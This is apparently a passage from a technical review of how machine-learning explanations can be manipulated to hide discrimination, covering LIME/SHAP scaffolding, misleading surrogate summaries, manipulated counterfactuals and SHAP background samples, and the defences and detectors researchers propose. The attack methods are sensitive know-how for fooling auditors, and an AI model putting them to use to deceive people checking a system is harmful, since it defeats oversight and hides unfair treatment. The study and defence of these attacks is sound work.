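m(x) = ψ(x), if x looks artificial

where ψ is a harmless model. Real applicants receive their decisions from f. The artificial inputs go to ψ, so the explanation, which depends heavily on them, describes ψ.

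To train the detector, Slack and colleagues took real records, made altered copies as LIME or Kernel SHAP would, labelled the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", and fitted a random forest to tell them apart. They made f as discriminatory as possible by having it use only race on the COMPAS data and on a dataset about crime in American communities, and only gender on a set of German credit records. On the first two datasets, ψ used one or two invented features unrelated to race as decoys. On the German data, it used a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They then counted the held-out records for which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation.

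| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

In the LIME explanations, the sensitive feature no longer ranked first but still came second or third about as often as the other irrelevant features did, so it looked like noise. SHAP was harder to fool because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. When two decoys jointly determine the output of ψ, this requirement spreads the total over several features, and the sensitive one sometimes ranks first. The paper's introduction claims that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test record, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

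A model built to deceive SHAP would also discriminate less consistently than its owner intended. On held-out real records, the version built to deceive LIME reproduced all of f's decisions, but the version built to deceive SHAP reproduced 91 per cent on COMPAS, 80 per cent on German Credit and 75 per cent on Communities and Crime. This happened because the detector misclassified some real records as artificial and sent them to the harmless model.

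### Summaries that name the wrong features

LaundryML gives up some fidelity to make outcomes look more equal. A summary can also mislead while matching nearly every decision, if it attributes the decisions to features that people find acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this is possible even at perfect fidelity. In their proof, a prohibited feature and an acceptable one always have the same value. The model approves whenever the prohibited feature is at least zero, and the explanation attributes approval to the acceptable feature being at least zero. The two rules give the same decision for every person, but the explanation names a feature that the model never uses.

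Real features rarely match so exactly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also derive a condition for the general case. The misleading summary disagrees with the model on a share of people no greater than

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here L is the disagreement of the best honest summary. ε_R is the disagreement between the original model and the best possible imitation that avoids the prohibited features. ε_A is the extra error from keeping those features out of a readable summary of that imitation. If the three are 2, 3 and 1 per cent, there is a misleading summary with a fidelity of at least 91 per cent. ε_R matters most, and it is small when a prohibited feature, such as race, can be inferred from other features, such as a postcode.

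To test the effect on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and left out the other two features. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could also find out how many people would trust it after seeing how it really worked.

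The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three summaries of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
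| Summary 2 | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The students knew that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but those who saw no mention of race or gender mostly trusted the model anyway. With about ten people in each condition, one student's answer changes a percentage by roughly ten points, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent may be chance, but the difference between 10 and 70 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason. The other six students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model, though this remedy depends on the tool giving accurate answers.

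High fidelity limits how much a summary can misstate the gap in outcomes between two groups. If the groups are equally large and the summary disagrees with the model on 1.8 per cent of people, the gap it shows can differ from the model's by at most 3.6 percentage points. An auditor who applied the third summary to real defendants and compared the results by race would therefore find most of any large disparity. At the Adult rule list's 9.2 per cent disagreement, the same calculation allows a summary to hide a gap of about 18 points. Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that a summary names the features the model uses.

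### Counterfactuals that favour one group

A model's owner can arrange for counterfactual explanations to give some applicants much less demanding advice than others. These explanations seem harder to fake, since an applicant can make the suggested changes, apply again and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that an owner can do this by exploiting the way many methods search for a counterfactual.

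Counterfactual search methods start at the applicant's record and repeatedly take small steps that improve an objective, which combines getting the desired decision with staying close to the original record. They stop when no small step improves it. If the model is curved, the search may stop at a distant counterfactual even though a nearer one exists, and a slightly different starting point may lead to the nearer one. The owner trains the model so that adding a small secret change, δ, to the records of a favoured group systematically leads the search to nearer counterfactuals.

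Training has two stages. In the first, the owner adjusts the model and δ so that the model stays accurate, δ stays small, and adding δ to the records of rejected applicants in the favoured group brings them close to approval. In the second, the owner fixes δ and trains the model further so that the distance to the counterfactual, which stands for the applicant's effort, is about the same for both groups when the search starts from their true records. When the search starts from a record with δ added, the distance must be much shorter for the favoured group.

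In the paper's loan example, the standard search gives a man and a woman similarly demanding advice. After the owner adds half a year to the man's age, the search finds him a much easier route to approval. An auditor who runs the search on the true records sees equal treatment, while the owner can quietly add this small change, δ, to men's records. On the German Credit and Communities and Crime datasets, Slack and colleagues obtained advice 2 to 20 times less demanding for the favoured group, without any loss of accuracy.

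The attack works on counterfactual methods that search by small improvements, including that of Wachter and colleagues, but does not apply directly to those that search differently. Slack and colleagues found that three changes can make explanations more robust to manipulation. The auditor can start the search from randomly shifted points and limit the features it may change, but only the owner can make the model less complex.

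### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generalize from such attacks in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model has no reason to deceive anyone, but a bank that must explain a refusal to an applicant who may sue has a strong incentive to choose an explanation the applicant cannot contest.

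Bordt and colleagues argue that local post-hoc explanations are inherently ambiguous when a model uses dozens or hundreds of features. Many different explanations fit the model's behaviour around one person, so a dishonest bank can choose one without stating anything demonstrably false. It could do little if each decision had only one correct explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that double the income would have secured the loan, when belonging to the favoured group would have been enough.

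Bordt and colleagues also argue that a person who receives an explanation can at best check that it is consistent with the decision. An examiner who wants to check more needs access to the model's decisions on many people, and with that access it is better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that these explanations cannot achieve the transparency that European law seeks. They examined the General Data Protection Regulation and a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act, and found neither clear about whether it requires explanations in the technical sense. They write that lawmakers who want to give companies no discretion would have to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

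The conclusion is convincing when an explanation is supposed to prove innocence, but less convincing for other uses. An applicant can still use an explanation to spot mistakes in the data on file, whatever the bank's motives. An explanation that names race as a reason also deserves attention, because a bank has no incentive to invent it. The interests of the bank and the applicant are also rarely completely opposed. The bank wants to keep good customers and avoid penalties, so its temptation to deceive depends on the chance of being caught.

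All the examples described above are laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers trained a model on public data and deliberately deceived an explanation method or a few dozen students. They show that such deception is feasible, but they do not measure how often companies practise it. The closest thing to a real case comes from research on Facebook's "Why I am seeing this" button, cited in *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019). That research found that the explanations of why users saw particular advertisements were "incomplete" and "can be misleading". Incomplete explanations can result from simplification as well as from an attempt to hide something, so this is not a documented case of fairwashing.

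### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan examine what a user can find out about an online service from outside. They compare the service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. Someone turned away sees only the decision and the stated reason, and can confirm that the reason fits the facts, since they are wearing white shoes and were refused entry.

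In their attack, the service first computes the discriminatory decision. It then constructs a second model that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision for this one user. Finally, it explains the second model. For any user, half of all possible yes-or-no models based on legitimate features give the required answer, because reversing the outputs of a model that gives a yes produces one that gives a no.

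If the original model is a decision tree, the service can build the second model by deleting every question about a prohibited feature and keeping the branch the user would have followed. Suppose a lender refuses foreign applicants whose debt is above average and approves everyone else. The lender tells a foreign applicant with above-average debt that it refuses people with above-average debt. This explanation is consistent with the refusal, so a user can't detect the lie from a single explanation.

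A second query can show that an explanation is false. If one applicant is refused and told that debt was the reason, but another with the same income and debt is approved, debt was not the full reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two profiles an incoherent pair if they agree on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. A model always has at least one such pair if it uses prohibited features, and none if it ignores them. Campaigners test bouncers for discrimination in the same way, by sending people who differ only in the suspected characteristic.

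It is hard to find two applicants who differ only in prohibited features but receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset and treated four features as prohibited: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and foreign status. For each of 50 applicants, they replaced these features with those of each of the other 49. Changing sex and marital status alone altered the decision in 0.27 per cent of cases, and changing all four features altered it in 4.25 per cent.

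If each test exposes the model with probability p, the probability that n independent tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To push that below 1 per cent, a user needs 107 pairs at the rate for all four features and 1,704 at the rate for sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan report higher counts, 160 and 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence, not the 99 per cent they state. These are too many tests for one customer, but a regulator could manage them unless the service limits or blocks queries.

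The rates were also low because the test used ordinary credit models, not models designed to discriminate, and these may have relied only slightly on the prohibited features. Le Merrer and Trédan expect incoherent pairs to become more common as a model discriminates more. If a lender decided by sex alone, changing the sex on any profile would change the decision and reveal the discrimination, provided that the service treated the altered profile like any other.

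### Comparing fidelity between groups

To search for incoherent pairs, an auditor has to invent profiles. If the company has published a surrogate model, the auditor can instead compare the surrogate's outputs with the original model's on real people and look for a pattern in the errors. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) bases its detector, FRAUD-Detect, on this comparison.

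The errors in a misleading rule list should be concentrated in one group. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A misleading list that approves the same men, the same 30 women and 16 more women reduces the gap from 20 points to 4. Its overall fidelity is 92 per cent, but it agrees with the model on every man and on only 84 per cent of the women. A list with the same overall fidelity that was not built to hide the gap would probably make mistakes about men and women at similar rates.

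A careful cheat could spread the errors across both sexes. A list that drops eight approved men and adds eight women also reduces the gap to 4 points, and its fidelity is 92 per cent for both sexes. But because men only lose approvals and women only gain them, a test that also separates people by the model's decision would still find the imbalance. FRAUD-Detect calculates how much fidelity measures differ between subpopulations. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that this difference is significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed explanations than for honest ones, and that the detector withstands an adversary who knows about it and tries to evade it.

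For this test, the auditor needs the surrogate's outputs, the original model's outputs for the same people, and each person's group. The test also checks for only one kind of deception. It would find little in Lakkaraju and Bastani's third bail summary, which agreed with the model on 98.2 per cent of defendants but misled the students through the features it named.

These comparisons all depend on the model's outputs being genuine. A company that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) therefore considers an auditor who checks the answers from the company's interface against a second, possibly imperfect, source of information about the system. For a lender, this might be decisions that past applicants have donated. Those records come from actual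 use, so the company cannot tailor them to the audit.

### Defending LIME and SHAP against scaffolding

Scaffolding works only if the owner's detector can tell artificial inputs from real ones. Slack and colleagues tested detectors of varying quality on the COMPAS data. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial inputs the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With a poor detector, both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the most important feature. The attack on LIME became highly effective once the F1 score exceeded 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 but needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely.

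An auditor can therefore defend the methods by generating altered inputs that resemble real people. To do this, the auditor needs a sample of real records, or at least good knowledge of which combinations of features occur. This approach also changes what the explanation means, as the two Shapley calculations for the loan applicant showed. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack and uses the COMPAS results of Slack and colleagues as a reference.

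Changing the settings offers less protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the auditor changed how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background records changed. Using both methods is more promising, because attacks built for LIME did not work on SHAP. But attacks built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME, and an owner who expected both methods could train a detector on both kinds of artificial input.

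An auditor who has real records with race or gender attached may not need either method, because the scaffolded model is built to discriminate on real records. In the COMPAS experiment, the underlying model rated every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. A simple comparison of outcomes by race would have exposed it, whatever the explanations showed. This supports the advice of Hall and colleagues to test for bias before using explanations, and the claim of Bordt and colleagues that direct tests can make an explanation redundant. Applicants who see only their own cases cannot compare outcomes across groups.

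### Proving that an explanation came from the deployed model

Cryptography can help a customer who can see neither the model nor other people's decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly, on the same model that made the decision, without disclosing the model's weights.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later find different weights that match it, so it cannot switch models between customers, or between the decision and the explanation. With each reply, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the statement is that LIME, run with fixed settings on the committed weights, produces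 the explanation in the reply.

LIME also depends on random samples around the customer's record, and a bank could keep drawing samples until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues have the bank commit to one random number in advance and the customer send another with the query. The sum of the two numbers determines the samples. To save computation, the proof shows only that LIME's fitted linear model is close enough to the best possible one, without repeating the whole fitting process.

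The researchers tested the system on neural networks and random forests, using three standard datasets and a server with 64 processors. For neural networks with standard LIME, the bank needed at most a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the customer could check the 13-kilobyte proof in 0.12 seconds. To do so, the customer needs the proof, the bank's commitment, and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the system treats as public.

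ExpProof would stop the attack in the bouncer problem, because the bank could no longer invent a new model for each explanation. But it would not stop scaffolding, because a bank could commit to a scaffolded model, including its detector, and then prove that it had run LIME on that model as promised. The explanation would be calculated correctly and still hide the discrimination. The proof also does not remove the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe, since someone still has to choose LIME and its settings.

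A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a property of the model itself. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which studies gaps in the assumptions behind such certificates, describes an insurer that proves its model's accuracy on a dataset the auditor chooses while keeping the model secret. The same technique can certify fairness. If the auditor chose real records, a scaffolded model would fail a fairness test because those are the records on which it discriminates. The certificate covers only the model the insurer has committed to, so customers would still need proof that the decisions about them came from that model.

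## Checking surrogate models against direct explanations

A surrogate model can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them, because it only approximates the model in use. If a surrogate tree splits on income, the original model may rely on income, or the tree may be using income as a rough substitute for a pattern it is too small to represent. An analyst can't tell which from the tree alone. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend, in their third guideline, backing up surrogate models with direct explanations, which come from the trained model itself.

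### A test with a known answer

Hall and colleagues illustrate the guideline with simulated data, for which they know the true rule. The outcome is 1 when

x₁ · x₄ + |x₈| · x₉² ≥ 0.42

and 0 otherwise, except that they flipped about 15 per cent of the outcomes at random. Hall, whose earlier paper describes the same test more fully, also included eight noise features that have no effect on the outcome. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In this rule x₁ interacts with x₄, and x₈ with x₉. The cutoff connects the two pairs as well, because once one product has pushed the total far above 0.42, the other hardly matters.

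Hall trained a gradient boosting machine on the data and fitted a surrogate tree to its predictions. In such a tree, features that appear often and near the top are probably important, and a feature directly below another may interact with it. The four real features were prominent in Hall's tree, and x₉ seemed to interact with x₁ and x₄ when x₉ was between about −0.92 and 1.04.

For the direct check, Hall plotted the boosted model's partial dependence curve for x₉, along with individual curves for records across the range of predictions. Most curves had the U shape expected from x₉², but between about −1 and 1, the curves for records with high predictions departed from the average. Two invented records, both with x₈ = 1, illustrate why. The first has x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 1, so its total is 1 + x₉², which always exceeds 0.42, and its curve is flat. The second has x₁ = 1 and x₄ = −1, so its total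 is x₉² − 1, which reaches 0.42 only when x₉ is below about −1.19 or above about 1.19. The average of the two curves dips in the middle and matches neither of them.

The diverging curves show that x₉ interacts with another feature in the boosted model, but not which one. The tree suggests candidates, though taken alone these could result from a poor fit. Since the curves and the tree both point to the same range of x₉, the interaction is probably real. But Hall and colleagues knew the rule in advance, and neither paper reports how closely the tree matched the boosted model in this test.

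Hall measured how closely a surrogate tree matched a credit card model, where nobody knows the true rule. The tree, which had three levels, had an average R² of 0.86 over three parts of the data, with very little variation between them. The direct curves showed predicted risk jumping once the latest payment was two months late, except for customers with the lowest and highest predictions. Hall used the tree to suggest which other features, such as the size of an earlier payment, might explain these exceptions.

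### Telling a faulty explanation from a faulty model

Hall also used the simulated data to compare LIME, which fits a surrogate model around one record, with Tree SHAP, which works from the trained trees. The comparison covered three records, whose predictions from the model fell at the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. The key feature in the comparison is x₂, which is pure noise.

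| Record | Model's prediction | LIME's prediction | R² of LIME's fit | Weight of x₂ in LIME | Weight of x₂ in Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | Small | Small |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | Fairly large | Fairly large |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Largest of all | Small |

At the 90th percentile, LIME attributed more of the prediction to x₂ than to any real feature, while Tree SHAP gave it little weight. Hall suggests that x₂ may happen to rise and fall with the model's output near this record even though the model doesn't rely on it, which is consistent with the low R². At the median, Tree SHAP also gave x₂ a fairly large weight, larger than x₁'s, so the boosted model itself has probably picked up some of the noise.

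An analyst with only LIME would have seen the same symptom in both places, although one calls for a better explanation and the other for a better model. LIME's prediction at the median was off by 0.17, so its result there would have been weak evidence alone, but the direct method makes it credible.

### A local model of late payers

Hall and colleagues also compare the two kinds of explanation. They trained a single decision tree to predict credit card default, then fitted a linear model to the tree's predictions for customers whose latest payment was at least two months late. LIME normally perturbs one record, but this version used real customers, which also removes the artificial inputs that a scaffolded model needs to detect. The linear model had an R² of 0.73 and an intercept of 0.77.

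The linear model's coefficients are tiny. The largest, 0.0065, applies to customers who were also three months behind with the previous payment, and an extra 100,000 Taiwan dollars on the bill adds only about 0.003. The model therefore predicts a risk close to 77 per cent for most of these customers, and its R² of 0.73 means that it explains most of the small variation that remains. Hall and colleagues consider the fit and the intercept good enough for reasoning about late payers as a group and for comparing one customer with the rest.

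Tree SHAP compares each customer with the average of all customers, so the two explanations use different baselines. Suppose the average predicted risk is 22 per cent and one late payer's is 78 per cent. Tree SHAP divides the 56-point difference among the customer's features, and the late payment is likely to receive a large share. The linear model starts at 77 per cent, so it explains only the remaining point. Being late can't account for that point, because everyone in the group is late. Someone who compared only the two rankings would wrongly think they conflict.

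For one high-risk customer, Tree SHAP also gave weight to features that the decision tree never checked on the way to its prediction. This happens because Shapley values are calculated by treating some features as unknown. If the latest payment is unknown, the customer might go down another branch, where the tree checks other features. Hall and colleagues regard this as an advantage for explaining refusals, since a slightly different tree trained on similar data might check those features. But a customer would be wrong to read the weighted features as a record of how this tree reached its decision.

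### The dispute over COMPAS

Outsiders usually can't make the check the guideline recommends, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. Northpointe, the company behind this risk score, kept the formula secret. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to public criminal records. They fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 people, with race, age, sex, earlier offences, type of charge and later offences as inputs. This was in effect a surrogate model of whether COMPAS rated someone low risk or higher.

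According to the regression, a white man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony and has no earlier or later offences has a 17.9 per cent chance of a medium or high score. A black man with the same record has a 25.9 per cent chance. The ratio, 1.45, matches ProPublica's finding that black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to receive a higher score. However, the ratio depends on the defendant. If both men had five earlier offences, their chances would be 45 and 57 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 1.26.

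Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that the race effect might come from the way ProPublica modelled age. Northpointe's guide presents the score as a weighted sum that includes age directly. If so, the scores of people with no criminal history who were first arrested at their current age should form a straight line when plotted against age. The scores instead followed a curve that fell steeply among the young and flattened later. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the general score drops by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that.

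They then subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562, and that of boosted trees from 0.520 to 0.506. For every model that used race, they had found another almost as accurate without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it.

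ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, although Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. The bands still miss part of the effect, because the score falls by 0.82 points between 25 and 45 under the estimated curve, and those ages are all in one band. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so if that is also true within the bands, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

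The small change in error doesn't settle the matter in COMPAS's favour. Accounting for a constant gap of 0.2 points between two equal-sized groups would reduce the linear model's error only from 0.572 to 0.563, about the improvement Rudin and colleagues found. On their curve, 0.2 points corresponds to about three and a half years of age for someone under 33. They also had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

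Northpointe's reply supported one part of the reconstruction and undermined another. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the company called the formula in its guide "a clearly informal description" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers take this as a sign that age does enter the score through a curve. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they began to see a clearer link between the score and criminal history, so their earlier finding of a weak link may have come from using the wrong inputs.

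In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp disputed what ProPublica counted as bias. They objected that Northpointe had designed the scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica studied people awaiting trial, and that a difference in average scores between groups is not itself bias. They argued that the accepted test is whether a score predicts equally well for each group. Police rearrested 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of black defendants rated low risk, 53 and 56 per cent of those rated medium, and 73 and 75 per cent of those rated high. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, likewise says that the scales are equally accurate for both groups.

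ProPublica stood by its findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black people and 23 per cent of white people had received a medium or high score. Among those who did, COMPAS had rated 28 per cent of black people and 48 per cent of white people low risk. Both sides' figures are accurate counts from largely the same data. The rearrest rate was 52 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. When rates differ between groups, a score that predicts equally well for both will generally make unequal errors, so people still have to decide which kind of equality matters.

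These counts compare recorded scores with later events, so they don't depend on any surrogate model. Outsiders did have to rely on a surrogate to study whether COMPAS treats two otherwise identical people differently by race. That question remained open because they couldn't change an answer on the questionnaire and recalculate the score. Critics could at least test ProPublica's work, because it had published its data and code.

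### How often explanation methods disagree

People with access to the model face a different problem, because the explanations they compute often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the methods to agree on the leading features, their order and their signs, but not on the numbers.

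Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that appear in both top-k lists:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. Rank correlation compares whole orderings. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for unrelated orders. The researchers applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods.

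| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | All 15 pairs of methods on a neural network | Negative rank correlation on multiple defendants for 10 pairs |
| News articles | Top 11 words | Same word in the same rank less than 10% of the time for most pairs |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

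Some of the agreement could be due to chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average, so a score near that isn't evidence that the methods have found the same thing.

Some of the disagreement is harmless too. On the tabular data, the four gradient methods fell into two pairs, with poor agreement between the pairs. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline input and the actual one. The loan formula from earlier, 2 · income − 3 · debt − 1, produces the same split. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1, the gradient is (2,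 −3), which ranks debt first, while Gradient × Input gives (4, −3), which ranks income first. Both are exact, but the gradient measures the effect of one more unit, while the product measures how much the applicant's own values contribute.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately reflect a fault in the model.

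Fourteen participants said that they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, to report that 86 per cent lack a principled method. They credit Neely and colleagues (2021) with showing earlier that several popular methods rank features differently.

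### Results that depend on the settings

LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction from one run to the next, because its perturbations are random. More samples reduce this variation. On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues needed 3,000 perturbations before LIME's results became stable. Hall recommends cross-validation to estimate how much each contribution varies. He also advises checking the intercept, which may be distorted if many of LIME's samples lie outside the range of real data.

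More samples don't help when the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, a model with one input x and the output x³ has a gradient of zero at x = 0. If LIME explains the model at that point and its weighted perturbations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best straight line has a slope of 3s², which is 0.03 for s = 0.1 and 3 for s = 1. Each slope accurately describes its own neighbourhood, so an explanation that omits s is incomplete.

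Shapley values that account for correlations between features can give weight to a feature the model never uses, while those that ignore correlations give it none. Suppose the lender drops income from its formula and scores applicants with −3 · debt − 1, while income and debt have a correlation of 0.5. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, ignoring the correlation gives income 0 and debt −6, while accounting for it gives income −0.75 and debt −5.25, because income carries information about debt.

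An engineer who wants to know which inputs the formula uses needs the version that gives unused inputs a zero. An auditor looking for proxies may prefer the version that accounts for correlations, because it can show that the score is related to an attribute the model never receives. Ignoring correlations leaves room for scaffolding, but accounting for them requires an estimate of how the features vary together. If that estimate is poor, the attributions will be wrong.

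### Manipulating direct explanations

The third guideline relies on direct explanations being harder to get wrong than surrogate models. Direct explanations contain no error from fitting a second model, but a dishonest owner can still manipulate them.

Gradients can be manipulated because a function's slope can change sharply while its value hardly changes. Adding 0.01 · sin(10,000 · x) to a model moves its output by at most 0.01, but adds anything between −100 and 100 to its gradient. Shifting x by about 0.0003 moves the added gradient from one extreme to the other. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) exploited this kind of curvature in image classifiers, altering pictures imperceptibly so that the saliency map turned into a chosen image while the classifier's output stayed almost the same. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via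 Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) instead retrained the network, which changed its saliency maps with little loss of accuracy.

An owner can even change a model's gradients without affecting any real case. Suppose a lender records card debt, other debt and total debt. The total always equals the sum of the other two, so adding 50 · (total − card − other) to the score changes no applicant's result. If the score originally subtracted 3 for each unit of total debt, its gradient for total debt is now +47, as if more debt improved the score. Anders and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the owner can shape the model freely everywhere else.

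Partial dependence curves have the same weakness, because many of the altered records they average over are impossible. Suppose only 10 of 100 records could plausibly belong to a 22-year-old. If a lender approved 20 per cent of those and 64.4 per cent of the 90 impossible ones, the curve would show 60 per cent approval at age 22, hiding the low rate for realistic applicants. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) built attacks on this principle in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. Plotting a separate curve for each record would help an auditor, because the curves for the ten realistic records would lie far below the rest.

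Other attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the data used to compute the explanation. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, changed the dataset over which the partial dependence curve is averaged. Shapley values depend on a background sample, which defines the average case. With a linear formula, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the background average. For the applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, debt contributes −6 if the background's average debt is 0. If the lender selects background records with an average debt of 1.5, debt contributes only −1.5, which is smaller in size than income's contribution of 2. Laberge and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, selected such samples to be hard to distinguish from honest ones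 with statistical tests. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample independently.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods strengthens a finding only to the extent that the methods would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose one in five suspected interactions is real, and a method reports 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A report from one method raises the probability that an interaction is real from 20 to 67 per cent. If a second method has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the probability to 94 per cent. If both methods always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 67 per cent.

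In the simulated test, the surrogate tree and the individual curves are fairly independent checks. Hall fitted the tree to predictions on unaltered records, but it may be too simple to match the model. The curves require no fitting, but they use altered records, on which the model may behave oddly. LIME and Kernel SHAP are much more alike because both fit a linear model to the outputs for artificial inputs. Their correlation of 0.90 on photographs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP can also agree because they use the same misleading background sample.

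Every explanation method also reflects the faults of the model and the data. When a model relies on patients' identification numbers, as in the earlier example, all accurate explanations will show this. That consistency confirms only that the model uses the numbers, and the analyst needs to test the model on new patients to find out whether it should.

Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. This training may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain correctly, or it may make the chosen methods agree without making their explanations more accurate. To tell which happened, an analyst would have to test the explanations in a way that wasn't used in training, for example by changing the features they name in real records and checking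 whether the predictions change as expected.

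## Copying a model from gradients and feature attributions

The gradients that help an analyst check a surrogate model are equally useful to a thief who wants to copy a model. How much they help the thief depends on what the model's predictions already reveal.

### Copying from predictions alone

Tramèr and colleagues set the baseline in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). According to *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024), they attacked services that return confidence levels and accept incomplete records. They copied decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks by solving equations and tracing paths through a model.

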